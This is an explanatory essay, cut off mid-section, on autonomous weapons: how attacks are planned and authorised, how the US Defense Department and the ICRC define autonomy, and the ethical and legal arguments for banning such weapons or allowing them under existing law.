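# Autonomous weapons: whether machines may decide to kill, and the proposal to bind their choices to stated values

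## What an autonomous weapon is and how a decision to attack is made

An autonomous weapon, once a person has switched it on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The idea is older than artificial intelligence. A landmine works this way, and so does the radar-guided gun that many warships carry to shoot down incoming missiles. Software can now do more of the work. Armies fly drones that recognise vehicles on camera, and they are testing programs that draft a plan of attack in seconds. Such machines belong to a wider class called intelligent systems, which sense their surroundings, reason about goals and act. Governments, lawyers, engineers and campaigners disagree about how much of the decision to use force people may hand over to these machines.

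Part of the difficulty is that an attack involves many decisions, which different people make at different times, and software plays a much larger role in some of them than in others.

### One attack, step by step

A brigade might be ordered to hold a river crossing against an enemy advance. Armies divide the work differently, but most planned attacks go through roughly the same stages.

The mission order comes first and sets out what the brigade must achieve, with which forces and within what limits. People still set the purpose. Conveying that intent to machines across a scattered team is a major scientific hurdle, according to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). The laboratory is testing an interface that lets officers direct AI agents by drawing on a shared map.

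Next, somebody has to find the enemy. A reconnaissance drone sends back pictures of vehicles on a road, and the brigade must work out what they are, who they belong to and where they are going. Software already does much of this. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Ukrainian program Delta, which merges feeds from drones, commercial satellites and acoustic sensors with reports that civilians send in through chatbots. According to the paper, automatic target recognition, in which software labels an object in a picture as, say, a tank, is routine in Ukraine.

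The staff then works out what to do about the tanks. Military planners call each candidate plan a course of action. The brigade could shell the column on the road, send drones against it, or blow up the bridge and leave the column alone. The staff compares these plans by time, ammunition, likely losses and danger to civilians, which can take hours or days. The laboratory's experimental program COA-GPT, which soldiers tried out at Fort Irwin in California in July 2026, generates and compares courses of action, and its designers want to cut planning time to seconds. Larger operations take longer to plan. American planners work to a 72-hour timeline for daily air sorties, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees decision-support software as a reason to revisit that timeline.

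A commander then picks a plan, checks the target and the expected harm against the law and standing orders, and authorises the attack. A program could technically issue that authorisation, but policy prevents it. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that scan intelligence and present options to commanders within seconds. The Department of War, a name the Defense Department has also used since September 2025, says in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". But the policy is changing. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, relays a Bloomberg report that the department approved a new targeting doctrine in April, which opens the way to a larger role for AI in designating targets.

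A typical Ukrainian or Russian drone attack takes three to six people for each small drone, according to CSIS. Each drone has its own pilot, an operator watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander makes the final decision. Software can take over parts of the pilot's job. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article on the national security law website Just Security, describes an example from Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian raid on Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could correct their course after losing the radio signal.

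The last step is assessment, when somebody studies the footage to see whether the tanks are burning, whether the attack hit anyone else and whether to strike again. Software helps with this step too. Delta streams live video with AI analysis, and according to Just Security, AI in the war in Iran has been automating, or advising on, steps before and after a weapon fires.

### Where the definitions draw the line

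The Pentagon classifies weapons by one step in this chain, the selection of the target, regardless of how clever the machine is. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", where "engage" means use force against. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Autonomous weapons include a supervised kind, which an operator can stop before the damage becomes unacceptable. Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials, but purely semi-autonomous ones do not. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

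The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, uses almost the same words in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) to describe weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The paper adds that once the weapon is active, its sensors measure things such as heat, shape, movement or radio signals, and it strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a general description of, for example, one type of military vehicle. The person who switched it on does not choose the particular object it hits, and probably does not know when or where it will strike.

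The two definitions can classify the same weapon differently. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The article finds it unclear under the Pentagon's directive whether the drones may then hunt them one by one. The Pentagon counts a particular formation of tanks as a specific target group, so the swarm looks semi-autonomous at launch. But it considers a particular model of tank too broad to count as such a group, and if the drones can't tell the tanks the brigade saw from others of the same model, they are in effect targeting the model. Under the ICRC's definition, the drones seem to be acting as autonomous weapons whatever the brigade intended at launch, because they match sensor readings to a general profile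 and nobody chose the particular tank.

A United Nations group of government experts, the GGE on LAWS, has drafted its own wording. Its *Rolling text* (2025) applies to systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. States argued at length over "identify", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The word matters because each function added to the list can exclude weapons that leave that function to a person or do not perform it at all. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. That day its chair, Robert in den Bosch, put two understandings on record, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The first was that the test is what a system is capable of, whatever its designers intended it for. The second was that a formation the attackers have themselves identified is different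 from a class of targets within which the system chooses. The scattered tanks do not clearly fit either of those descriptions.

Most familiar systems are easier to place:

| System | What settles the target | Category for the U.S. Department of Defense | Autonomous for the ICRC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Whoever or whatever sets off the fuse | None: the directive does not apply to mines | Yes |
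| Ship defence gun in automatic mode | Radar and software, while a sailor can stop the gun | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Loitering munition that hunts radars | The munition's own sensor | Autonomous | Yes |
| Drone with automatic terminal guidance | The pilot; software steers the last stretch | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Target-recommending software | A commander, from options the software presents | None, unless it is part of a weapon system | No |

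A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it has a target to dive into. The term covers both drones that pick their own targets and drones whose operators pick for them. The Israeli Harpy has attacked radar emitters by itself since the early 1990s, while operators flew earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 by hand until the final dive. It is not always clear what a new weapon can do. Just Security treats Russia's V2U drone as a working example of full autonomy. CSIS also calls the V2U "fully autonomous", but holds that nobody has yet fielded a drone that does the whole job by itself.

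Militaries currently use autonomous weapons more narrowly than the definitions would allow. According to the ICRC, they generally target missiles, radars, warships and other plainly military objects, mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. An operator watches almost all of these weapons in real time. Mines are the main exception, and the harm they have done led states to write special treaties about them. The ICRC also sees these limits on use loosening as militaries invest in swarms and in weapons for a wider range of targets.

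### Advice and attack

Agent Network and the Harpy may both rely on software to find a radar, but with Agent Network a person still has to choose that radar before anyone fires at it. That choice separates decision support from autonomous attack, so software can do most of the identifying and planning in an attack that nobody would classify as autonomous.

In the CSIS paper, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover any software that selects and engages targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a munition or directs a whole force from a server. Their reason is that a drone that cannot select a target may be controlled by a program that can. Software that only gives advice would still fall outside the definition, but an army could no longer describe each of its drones as semi-autonomous while the network controlling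 them selected the targets. This seems right, but it doesn't address a harder case, in which a person chooses every target but has only a few seconds to do it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate usually describes these arrangements by where the human stands relative to a decision "loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches the terms to the Pentagon's categories. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets an operator has selected (semi-autonomous). With a human on the loop, it selects and engages targets itself while someone watches and can stop it (operator-supervised). With the human out of the loop, it needs no human involvement after activation. These terms are unofficial, and Pentagon policy never uses "human in the loop", according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous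 Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

Some researchers think the labels do more harm than good. One problem is that "on the loop" and "out of the loop" can be hard to distinguish. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, classes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its sector as out of the loop, even though the commander can switch it off. It classes the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence the same way. People can intervene in these systems, but they cannot watch and react anywhere near as fast as the machine.

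The labels also don't distinguish what a machine can do from what its owners let it do. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", and the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still decides whether to engage each potential target, which would put the human "in the loop". Different orders could remove that human decision without any change to the drone.

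Much of the control over a weapon does not depend on a person's role at the moment of firing. A 2020 joint report by the ICRC and a Stockholm peace research institute, summarised in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, includes limits on the type of target among the controls a weapon needs. A gun that fires by itself, but only at missiles over open sea, may be more tightly controlled than a program whose operator approves hundreds of targets a day. The article cautions, however, that human input at an earlier stage cannot replace control at the time of use.

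Even "in the loop", the most reassuring label, can mean anything from studying a target for an hour to approving it with a quick click. Witnesses told the US Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Diplomats tend to debate standards for human involvement rather than whether a human is "in the loop". Many states and campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", while the United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither phrase has an agreed definition, but the Congressional Research Service explains that the US standard means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it.

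### What the law and the orders require

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies whether a person or a machine chooses the target. It places three duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack, and the example of the brigade at the river can illustrate them.

Distinction means attacking only combatants and military objectives. Enemy tanks are military objectives by their nature. A civilian lorry carrying enemy troops to the front is a lawful target, but it stops being one when it returns to civilian use.

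Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose a damaged tank has stopped beside a block of flats full of people. The tank is still a lawful target, but flattening the building to destroy the tank would be unlawful, because the military gain is small and the likely loss of life is large. The law gives no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, so commanders have to use their judgment.

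Precaution means doing everything feasible to check the target, choose methods that spare civilians and call off an attack that turns out to be wrong. If a bus full of evacuees pulls up beside the tanks while the brigade can still recall the drones, the brigade has to reconsider the attack and may have to cancel it.

Autonomous weapons make these duties harder to fulfil because the judgement has to be made in advance. The ICRC argues that whoever activates such a weapon must be satisfied, at that moment, that every strike it might make will be lawful, over the whole area and for as long as it stays active. In its view this is possible only under strict limits on the targets, place and duration. The ICRC also maintains that nobody can reduce judgements about who or what is a lawful target entirely to a quantitative formula, a claim that anyone hoping to write such judgements into software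 has to answer.

Rules of engagement are orders that specify when and how force may be used in a given operation, and they are often stricter than the law. The law might permit a strike on a tank 300 metres from a hospital, while the rules of engagement forbid it or reserve the decision for a general. They can also change from one operation to the next. The U.S. Department of Defense requires everyone who authorises or operates an autonomous weapon to follow the applicable rules of engagement as well as the law of war. A system that chooses its own targets or plans therefore has to comply with both.

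### Three answers

Supporters of prohibition want a treaty that stops machines from deciding to kill, although the ICRC would ban only weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and would restrict the rest. Supporters of existing law, among them the United States and Russia, argue that the law of armed conflict and ordinary military command can already govern these weapons, and that a ban would give up their advantages, including greater accuracy. The third and least known proposal would let a system choose only among courses of action that it has scored against ethical and mission goals set by people in advance.

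## The case for prohibiting machines from deciding to kill

People who oppose autonomous weapons usually raise one of two objections. Some expect the machines to make mistakes, for example by shooting a soldier who is trying to surrender. Others would object even to a machine that never made a mistake. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which grew out of a meeting of philosophers, engineers and campaigners, suggests that the second objection may be more interesting for policy, because nobody can easily predict how good the technology will get. A ban based only on errors would also lose its justification once engineers had fixed them, so the strongest case for prohibition grants that the weapons might one day work well.

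### A human decision behind every death

Christof Heyns, a South African law professor, was the United Nations' independent expert on unlawful killings when he took up the subject. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, asks whether it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide whom to kill, even if the machine obeys the law and saves lives on average. His argument runs roughly as follows:

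1. Most legal and moral codes assume that a human being makes any decision to take a life. The Hague Convention on land warfare, for instance, requires combatants "to be commanded by a person".
2. Whoever makes that decision has to deliberate and to take on the moral cost of each death.
3. A machine can do neither, because it has no morality and no life of its own to lose.
4. Machines should therefore not have the power of life and death over people.

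The argument depends mostly on the second step, which Heyns supports with history. The leaders who made the central military decisions of the world wars went on to found the United Nations, and he attributes the absence of a third world war partly to the insistence that humans answer for killing. This evidence is weak, since nuclear weapons could also explain the peace. But the step has intuitive appeal even without the history. Most people would think worse of a general who drew lots to decide which enemy position to destroy, even if each position was a lawful target.

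If Heyns is right, his argument protects enemy soldiers as well as civilians, which is unusual because the rules on targeting offer little protection to a soldier who is still fighting. In 2016 Heyns told a UN meeting that letting machines decide whom to kill would "reduce those humans to objects". Supporters call this the dignity argument. They believe it matters not only whether a person dies but also how, including who made the decision and in what way.

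In 2013 Heyns asked states to stop testing, making and using the weapons until they had agreed on rules, but he did not ask for a ban. He put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to deploy them.

*On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) goes further and calls for a treaty. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues that existing law already requires a human decision, so a ban would only make that requirement explicit. He starts with how much interpretation the law involves. Suppose a man stands at a window with a phone while troops pass below. Civilians lose their protection if they take a direct part in the fighting, so a soldier has to judge whether the man's call is likely to cause military harm, whether the harm would follow directly from it, and whether he means to help one side against the other. The Red Cross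 has published guidance on these three tests, but someone still has to apply it to each case.

Asaro then argues that the law requires more than a correct decision. People have a legal duty to consider the lives that an attack may take, and they can fulfil it only by actually considering them. Generals pass authority down to privates through a chain of people who can each answer for what they do. A commander has no right to pass that authority on to a machine, because a machine can't answer for anything. Asaro concludes that a human must judge the use of lethal force to be legitimate "in each and every case".

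He compares this with a trial. Defendants have a right to question the rules and to appeal to the understanding of another human being, and a program that replaced the judge would take away that right however accurate its verdicts were. The comparison has an obvious weakness, because an infantryman never gets to plead his case to the gunner aiming at him. Armed conflict offers very little due process even when humans make every decision.

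Asaro has a good answer to people who say that machines might make fewer errors than soldiers. He says that if software can tell civilians from fighters better than any human, the army should give it to the soldier as an adviser. That works when there is time to take advice, as there might be for the brigade planning its attack at the river crossing, but not for a ship with a missile a few seconds away. Asaro accepts that states would have to debate whether a treaty should exempt missile defences. His proposal also means that some commanders will overrule good advice and kill people whom the machine would have spared.

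### Shells, mines and human killers

Armies already kill people nobody has looked at. An artillery crew may fire at map coordinates 20 kilometres away, and a shell is no more able to respect its victims than a drone is. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that critics have struggled to explain why being killed by a robot should be morally different from being killed by a long-range weapon under human control.

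The usual reply is that somebody chose where to aim the shell. On this view, the gunner made a decision about particular people, even without seeing them, whereas someone who activates an autonomous weapon decides only on a category of target because, as the ICRC stresses, data from the weapon's sensors determines which members of that category are struck.

Landmines are a harder comparison, because whoever lays a mine doesn't know who will step on it. Supporters of a ban welcome the example because most states have outlawed anti-personnel mines, and Heyns counts the missing human decision among the reasons. But campaigners against mines talked mainly about the civilians they maimed, and the ICRC itself observes that earlier debates about weapons focused on their effects, whereas this one is also about process. So the mine treaty shows that states will ban a weapon whose user doesn't choose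 the victim, but not that they banned it for that reason.

Another objection is that there may be nothing dignified about being killed by a human. Soldiers sometimes kill out of revenge, panic or prejudice. Heyns admits that robots would not, and adds that they do not rape. He answers that humans can also do better than the law requires. A sniper who sees that an enemy soldier is half asleep over breakfast may hold his fire even though the law would let him shoot. A machine that attacks whatever matches its target profile will not hold back unless someone has programmed it to. Heyns worries that armies of machines built to meet the legal minimum would remove this possibility of mercy from war.

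This seems to be the most convincing form of the dignity argument, but it applies to fewer weapons than its supporters would like. Mercy is only possible when someone is close enough to see the target and has time to think. Replacing a sniper with a machine removes that chance, which an artillery crew rarely has anyway. So the argument is strong against weapons that hunt individual people but weak against systems that shoot down missiles.

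The philosopher Robert Sparrow, of Monash University in Australia, argues that a just attack requires a relationship between two people, in which the attacker acknowledges what makes the other a legitimate target. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he finds the case for calling autonomous weapons evil in themselves weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still strong enough to support a ban. Skerker and colleagues are not persuaded by his version. They argue that weapons considered evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, while a bullet fired by a robot hurts no more than any other bullet.

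They propose a kind of contract instead. People who become soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to opponents who can understand what a human life is worth. A robot can't understand this, so an army that sends one breaks the terms. The proposal explains why using these weapons would wrong soldiers in particular. It fits volunteers better than conscripts, who never agreed to anything, and the three philosophers say that a more complicated argument would be needed for conscripts. They offer the contract to explain why many people recoil from these weapons, and don't expect it to convert sceptics. They take no position on whether the wrong would outweigh the lives that the weapons might save.

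Even a sound dignity argument would not by itself justify a treaty. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* breaks the prohibitionist view into three claims: using these weapons without meaningful human control violates human dignity, so it is morally wrong, and so it should be illegal. The last claim needs separate support, because the law of armed conflict permits many things that are hard to reconcile with human dignity.

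### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published a different argument in 2015, about the killer's motives rather than the victim's standing. According to Simpson's summary in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (2024), they argue that even if a machine could make moral decisions as good as a human's, armies should not deploy it, because it could not act for the right reasons. Simpson rejects the argument as unsound.

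The three philosophers ask readers to imagine two soldiers. One obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets, but does so because he hates their race. The other is a sociopath who follows orders but cannot be moved by moral reasons. Neither has broken the law of armed conflict, yet most people would be uneasy about having them in the army, and more so if the government recruited such soldiers as a matter of policy. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath because, even if it hits the right targets, it does not respond to the reasons that make them the right ones.

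These examples rest on an old idea about just war. Augustine and Aquinas both held that soldiers need a proper intention when they kill, and on this argument, so does whatever chooses the target. Acting for a reason seems to require beliefs and desires, which probably require some form of consciousness. A weapon with none of these can't act for good reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether software could ever have such states, but few people would attribute them to a loitering munition.

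Shells and ordinary mines have no reasons either. Defenders of the requirement reply that a shell doesn't choose anyone. The person who fires it does, and can have good or bad reasons. The requirement applies only once a machine takes over the choice. This has an odd result for mines. A mine that could recognise children and not explode under them would be choosing its victims, so it would be open to an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary mine, which blows up anybody. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept this, but add that the new mine might still be better overall because it would spare civilians.

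As that concession shows, they think there is always a serious reason against letting a machine make life-or-death decisions, but that a large enough moral gain could outweigh it. They therefore do not propose an absolute prohibition.

*Should we stop killer robots* (2015), from the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, uses invented numbers to test how large a gain in accuracy would have to be to outweigh a machine's lack of moral judgement. In its example, a human soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and makes factual mistakes, while a machine with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, the soldier would pick 15 more wrong targets than the machine, and it would be difficult to explain to those victims' families why his better motives mattered more.

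The argument also has a problem when machines are compared with real soldiers. A machine that cannot act for reasons cannot act for bad ones, and Skerker, Purves and Jenkins concede that the objection "cuts both ways". *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that an army should prefer a weapon incapable of acting for the wrong reason to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. The preference would reverse only if the troops were ideal. Defenders could reply that having no reasons is itself a fault, as the sociopath is meant to show. That is plausible, but it makes the machine no worse than the racist. The argument gives armies a reason to hesitate, although on its own it is not strong enough to support a ban.

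### Cheap weapons and easier wars

Many of the scientists who support a ban worry more about who will own the weapons than about the morality of each killing. According to The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, AI researchers published an open letter in July 2015 asking for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, and more than 2,700 AI and robotics researchers soon signed it. The signatories predicted an arms race if any major military power pressed ahead with such weapons. The Conversation's *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots*, whose writer disagrees with the signatories, quotes their forecast that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

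Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made the best-known version of this argument, including in his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures. It depends on the number of people needed to carry out an attack. A rifle needs a soldier to fire it, and a small attack drone in Ukraine currently takes three to six people to operate. An attack with 10,000 such drones would need 30,000 to 60,000 people, whom somebody would have to recruit, train and persuade. If each drone finds its own victims, a handful of people could launch all of them. Russell therefore regards small anti-personnel drones as potential weapons of mass destruction. Unlike nuclear weapons, they require no rare materials, and their owner could use them to target one part of a population, such as men of fighting age.

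The need for many willing soldiers has also protected people from their own governments. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and an army may turn against a dictator. Heyns warns that a state could use autonomous weapons to suppress demonstrations, and cites the observation that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups.

One objection is that terrorists don't obey treaties. Small drones, cameras and processors are ordinary commercial goods, and Heyns notes that the same robot can defuse a bomb or carry one. Asaro replies that the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions have not eliminated those weapons, but have made them harder to sell at a profit and more diplomatically damaging to use. This answers part of the objection, because a treaty could discourage companies from producing lethal drones by the million, and a mass attack of the kind Russell describes would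 need production on roughly that scale. A treaty would do much less to stop a small group from adding targeting software to a few dozen drones bought in a shop.

Heyns also worries that wars will become easier to start. People are reluctant to fight because they do not want to die, to lose people they love or to kill. A government that can send machines avoids much of this reluctance at home, and voters may come to see war as a question of money and diplomacy. Heyns suspects that in many cases governments will send machines where they might otherwise have used no force at all, because they could not have won support for sending troops. In those cases the machines would not be replacing soldiers, as their supporters will say. Even if each war killed fewer people, more wars could kill more in total.

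The same reasoning would count against body armour, smart bombs and anything else that keeps soldiers alive. Heyns answers that reducing a soldier's risk is different from removing one side from danger altogether, and he doubts that "war" is still the right word for the latter. But this difference doesn't distinguish autonomous weapons from remotely piloted ones, whose crews may already be on another continent. According to a reply to the critics published by the Oxford Martin School, a research centre at Oxford University, American drone attacks in Pakistan and Yemen did greatly increase, but this may not reveal anything general about riskless weapons. The increase is consistent with what Heyns fears, but it doesn't show how many of the attacks would have happened anyway with crewed aircraft.

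Autonomous weapons might also start fighting when no government wants them to. Asaro compares this to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs reacting to one another helped push the main American share index down about 9%. Two fleets of autonomous weapons facing each other across a border could escalate in a similar way before any politician had heard about the first shot. Requiring a human to approve each attack would slow the escalation. Unlike the dignity argument, this argument applies equally to weapons that only attack other machines.

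### What the Red Cross wants banned

These arguments support different prohibitions. The dignity argument mainly concerns weapons that kill people, while the fear of accidental escalation concerns weapons that behave unpredictably, whatever their targets. The ICRC's official position, adopted in May 2021, roughly follows this division. It asks states to adopt two bans and a set of restrictions.

The first ban would cover autonomous weapons designed or used so that nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. A likely example is a drone that keeps learning during a mission and so changes what it treats as a target. The ICRC's main reason is legal. A commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will do cannot direct it at a lawful target, so its effects are liable to be indiscriminate.

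The second ban would cover autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against people. The ICRC defends this ban on ethical as well as legal grounds. In its 2018 report, it had already suggested that the loss of human agency, responsibility and dignity might rule out such weapons, and had doubted that anyone could program a machine to recognise an enemy combatant, because a person's status can change in a moment. A soldier who is a lawful target while fighting becomes a protected person, still in the same uniform, once he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight.

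The ICRC would allow all other autonomous weapons under restrictions. It wants states to limit:

- the targets, for instance to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars;
- the area, the duration and the scale of use, so that a person can still make a judgement about a specific attack;
- the situations, for instance to places where there are no civilians or civilian objects;
- the machine's independence, by requiring effective human supervision and the ability to step in and switch it off in time.

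Under these proposals, a ship could keep its automatic gun and an air force its munition that hunts radars. A sentry gun that fired by itself at anyone who crossed a line would be illegal. The brigade's swarm could probably still hunt tanks if the brigade kept it to a small area with no civilians and could call it off.

However, tanks have crews, and the ICRC acknowledges that weapons aimed at objects can kill the people inside or nearby. It is hard to see why a machine's decision to kill should offend the dignity of a soldier on foot but not that of a soldier in a tank. One answer is that a tank is much easier to recognise than a soldier on foot, who can be mistaken for a farmer. That is a sensible reason for the distinction, but it concerns errors, and the dignity argument is supposed to hold even when the machine makes none. The ICRC's distinction looks like a compromise between the moral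 objection and what states might accept.

Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign of 270 organisations, similarly wants a treaty that prohibits systems that inherently operate without meaningful human control and systems that target people. Its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned in November 2026, before a conference to review the existing treaty on conventional weapons, that a failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

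### The public conscience

Supporters of a ban also say that the public is on their side, which could matter legally because of the Martens clause. The clause, which first appeared in the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. Heyns treats it as a binding rule. The ICRC reports a dispute over whether it is a legal test that a weapon can fail or only an ethical guideline. Either way, the clause means that states cannot assume a new weapon is lawful just because no treaty mentions it.

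The clause does not specify how to find out what the public conscience is, but one way is to ask people. In late 2020 the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 19,000 adults in 28 countries on behalf of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. It described weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention, contrasted them with present-day drones, and asked how people felt about the use of such weapons in war. Sixty-two per cent were opposed, 21% were in favour and the rest were unsure. A similar Ipsos poll in 26 countries two years earlier had found 61% opposed. About two thirds of the opponents in 2020 said the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill.

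These are large and fairly stable majorities. But Ipsos conducted the survey online, so in poorer countries its respondents were more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. Respondents also judged the weapons in the abstract, with no enemy and nothing to gain from using them. An earlier survey of 1,000 Americans, which the political scientist Charli Carpenter designed in 2013, found 55% opposed and 26% in favour, but it had a similar limitation.

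Public support for autonomous weapons depends considerably on context. In two experiments with American respondents, published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz gave different groups different scenarios to read. Respondents were significantly more supportive of developing the weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them if doing so would protect American troops. Horowitz concluded that researchers should be modest in their claims about public attitudes to a technology that few people have encountered.

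One interpretation is that the opposition is shallow. Another is that people still think the weapons are wrong but are more afraid of facing them unarmed, much as someone may hate nuclear weapons and still want their country to have them. The experiments can't easily distinguish between the two, because people may be willing to use a weapon they morally disapprove of. If the second interpretation is right, the results help the case for a treaty, since a ban that rivals also observed would remove the main reason for setting the objection aside.

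Polls are also only one kind of evidence about the public conscience. The ICRC also counts the work of doctors who treat a weapon's victims, the testimony of survivors, and appeals by veterans and religious figures, all of which contributed to earlier bans. States agreed to prohibit blinding laser weapons in 1995 after the ICRC appealed to the "conscience of humanity". Skerker, Purves and Jenkins would not dismiss survey results, but want them critically assessed before anyone treats them as proof that a weapon is evil in itself. Supporters of a ban can fairly cite the polls as evidence of widespread moral unease, but they have much less evidence that a public at war would want its own army to obey the ban if the enemy did not.

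## The case for allowing autonomous weapons under existing law

Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that human soldiers kill many people they shouldn't, that machines could do better in some situations, and that the law of armed conflict already forbids using machines that can't. If they are right, a treaty banning the whole category would lead to more deaths, because it would also ban the weapons that make fewer mistakes. Few defenders claim that today's machines are ready to replace soldiers.

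### Fear, anger and revenge

The best-known humanitarian argument comes from *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Arkin begins with how soldiers behave. In 2006 a US Army mental health team gave an anonymous questionnaire to 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines serving in Iraq. About 10% admitted to mistreating civilians by needlessly hitting or kicking them or damaging property. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect, and 17% thought troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

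Troops who were very angry, had seen heavy combat or showed signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated civilians. A machine does not get angry or seek revenge, so Arkin expects it to avoid such abuses.

His argument about fear is separate and probably stronger. Suppose a car speeds towards a checkpoint at night. The soldier on duty has a few seconds to decide whether the driver is a bomber or a father rushing to hospital, and if he waits to find out, he may die. A robot could wait until the car stopped, because the army would be risking only a robot.

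Arkin also points out that people under stress tend to see what they expect. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed a fighter was diving towards them, although the ship's computers had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing. Finally, Arkin suggests that a robot working alongside soldiers could record what they do and report crimes that their comrades would keep quiet about.

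He claims only that such machines might eventually follow the law better than people do, not that they would be perfect. He has in mind narrow missions such as clearing a building or countering snipers, and he has also designed software meant to keep a robot within the law.

The survey only partly supports this argument, because it measured attitudes and mostly minor abuse, and it can't show that a robot would have done better. Bombs and shells that people drop or fire calmly from a distance also kill many of the civilians who die in modern wars, and removing anger from the decision would not save them.

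### A tolerable rate of wrongful killing

Arkin's case depends on results. Many philosophers distrust arguments that simply add up lives, because a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller try to defend autonomous weapons without relying on such arguments. They accept the usual assumption of just war theory that each person has a right not to be killed wrongly, and that a larger benefit to others does not cancel that right.

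Every weapon sometimes kills the wrong people, but hardly anyone concludes that all weapons are impermissible. Simpson and Müller argue that the test for an autonomous weapon should be whether its rate of wrongful killing is tolerable. Engineers already work to this kind of standard. They may design a bridge to survive any storm likely within a century, knowing that a worse one could bring it down. Deaths from such a collapse would be terrible, but they wouldn't show that building the bridge was wrong.

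Simpson and Müller consider a rate tolerable if the weapon redistributes the risks of war fairly. An army that sends machines makes its own soldiers safer. Villagers would have a serious complaint if this exposed them to more danger than soldiers would have, but it is harder to see what they could object to if they were at least as safe as before. Simpson and Müller think that some autonomous weapons will meet this test, and that governments have a duty to regulate how companies design and make them.

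This standard is more demanding than "better than nothing", but someone still has to choose what to compare the weapon with. A weapon could be safer than an exhausted 19-year-old with a rifle and more dangerous than a careful drone crew with an hour to watch the target. A lower error rate can also mean more deaths. If soldiers would have made 100 attacks and hit the wrong people in 10, and cheap machines make 300 attacks and hit the wrong people in 5% of them, the machines make 15 such mistakes. Heyns's worry that machines make force easier to use therefore counts against this argument too.

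The tolerable-rate test will not persuade anyone who fully accepts the dignity argument. But it does show that a weapon can have faults, as every soldier does, and still be permissible.

### Speed, jamming and soldiers' lives

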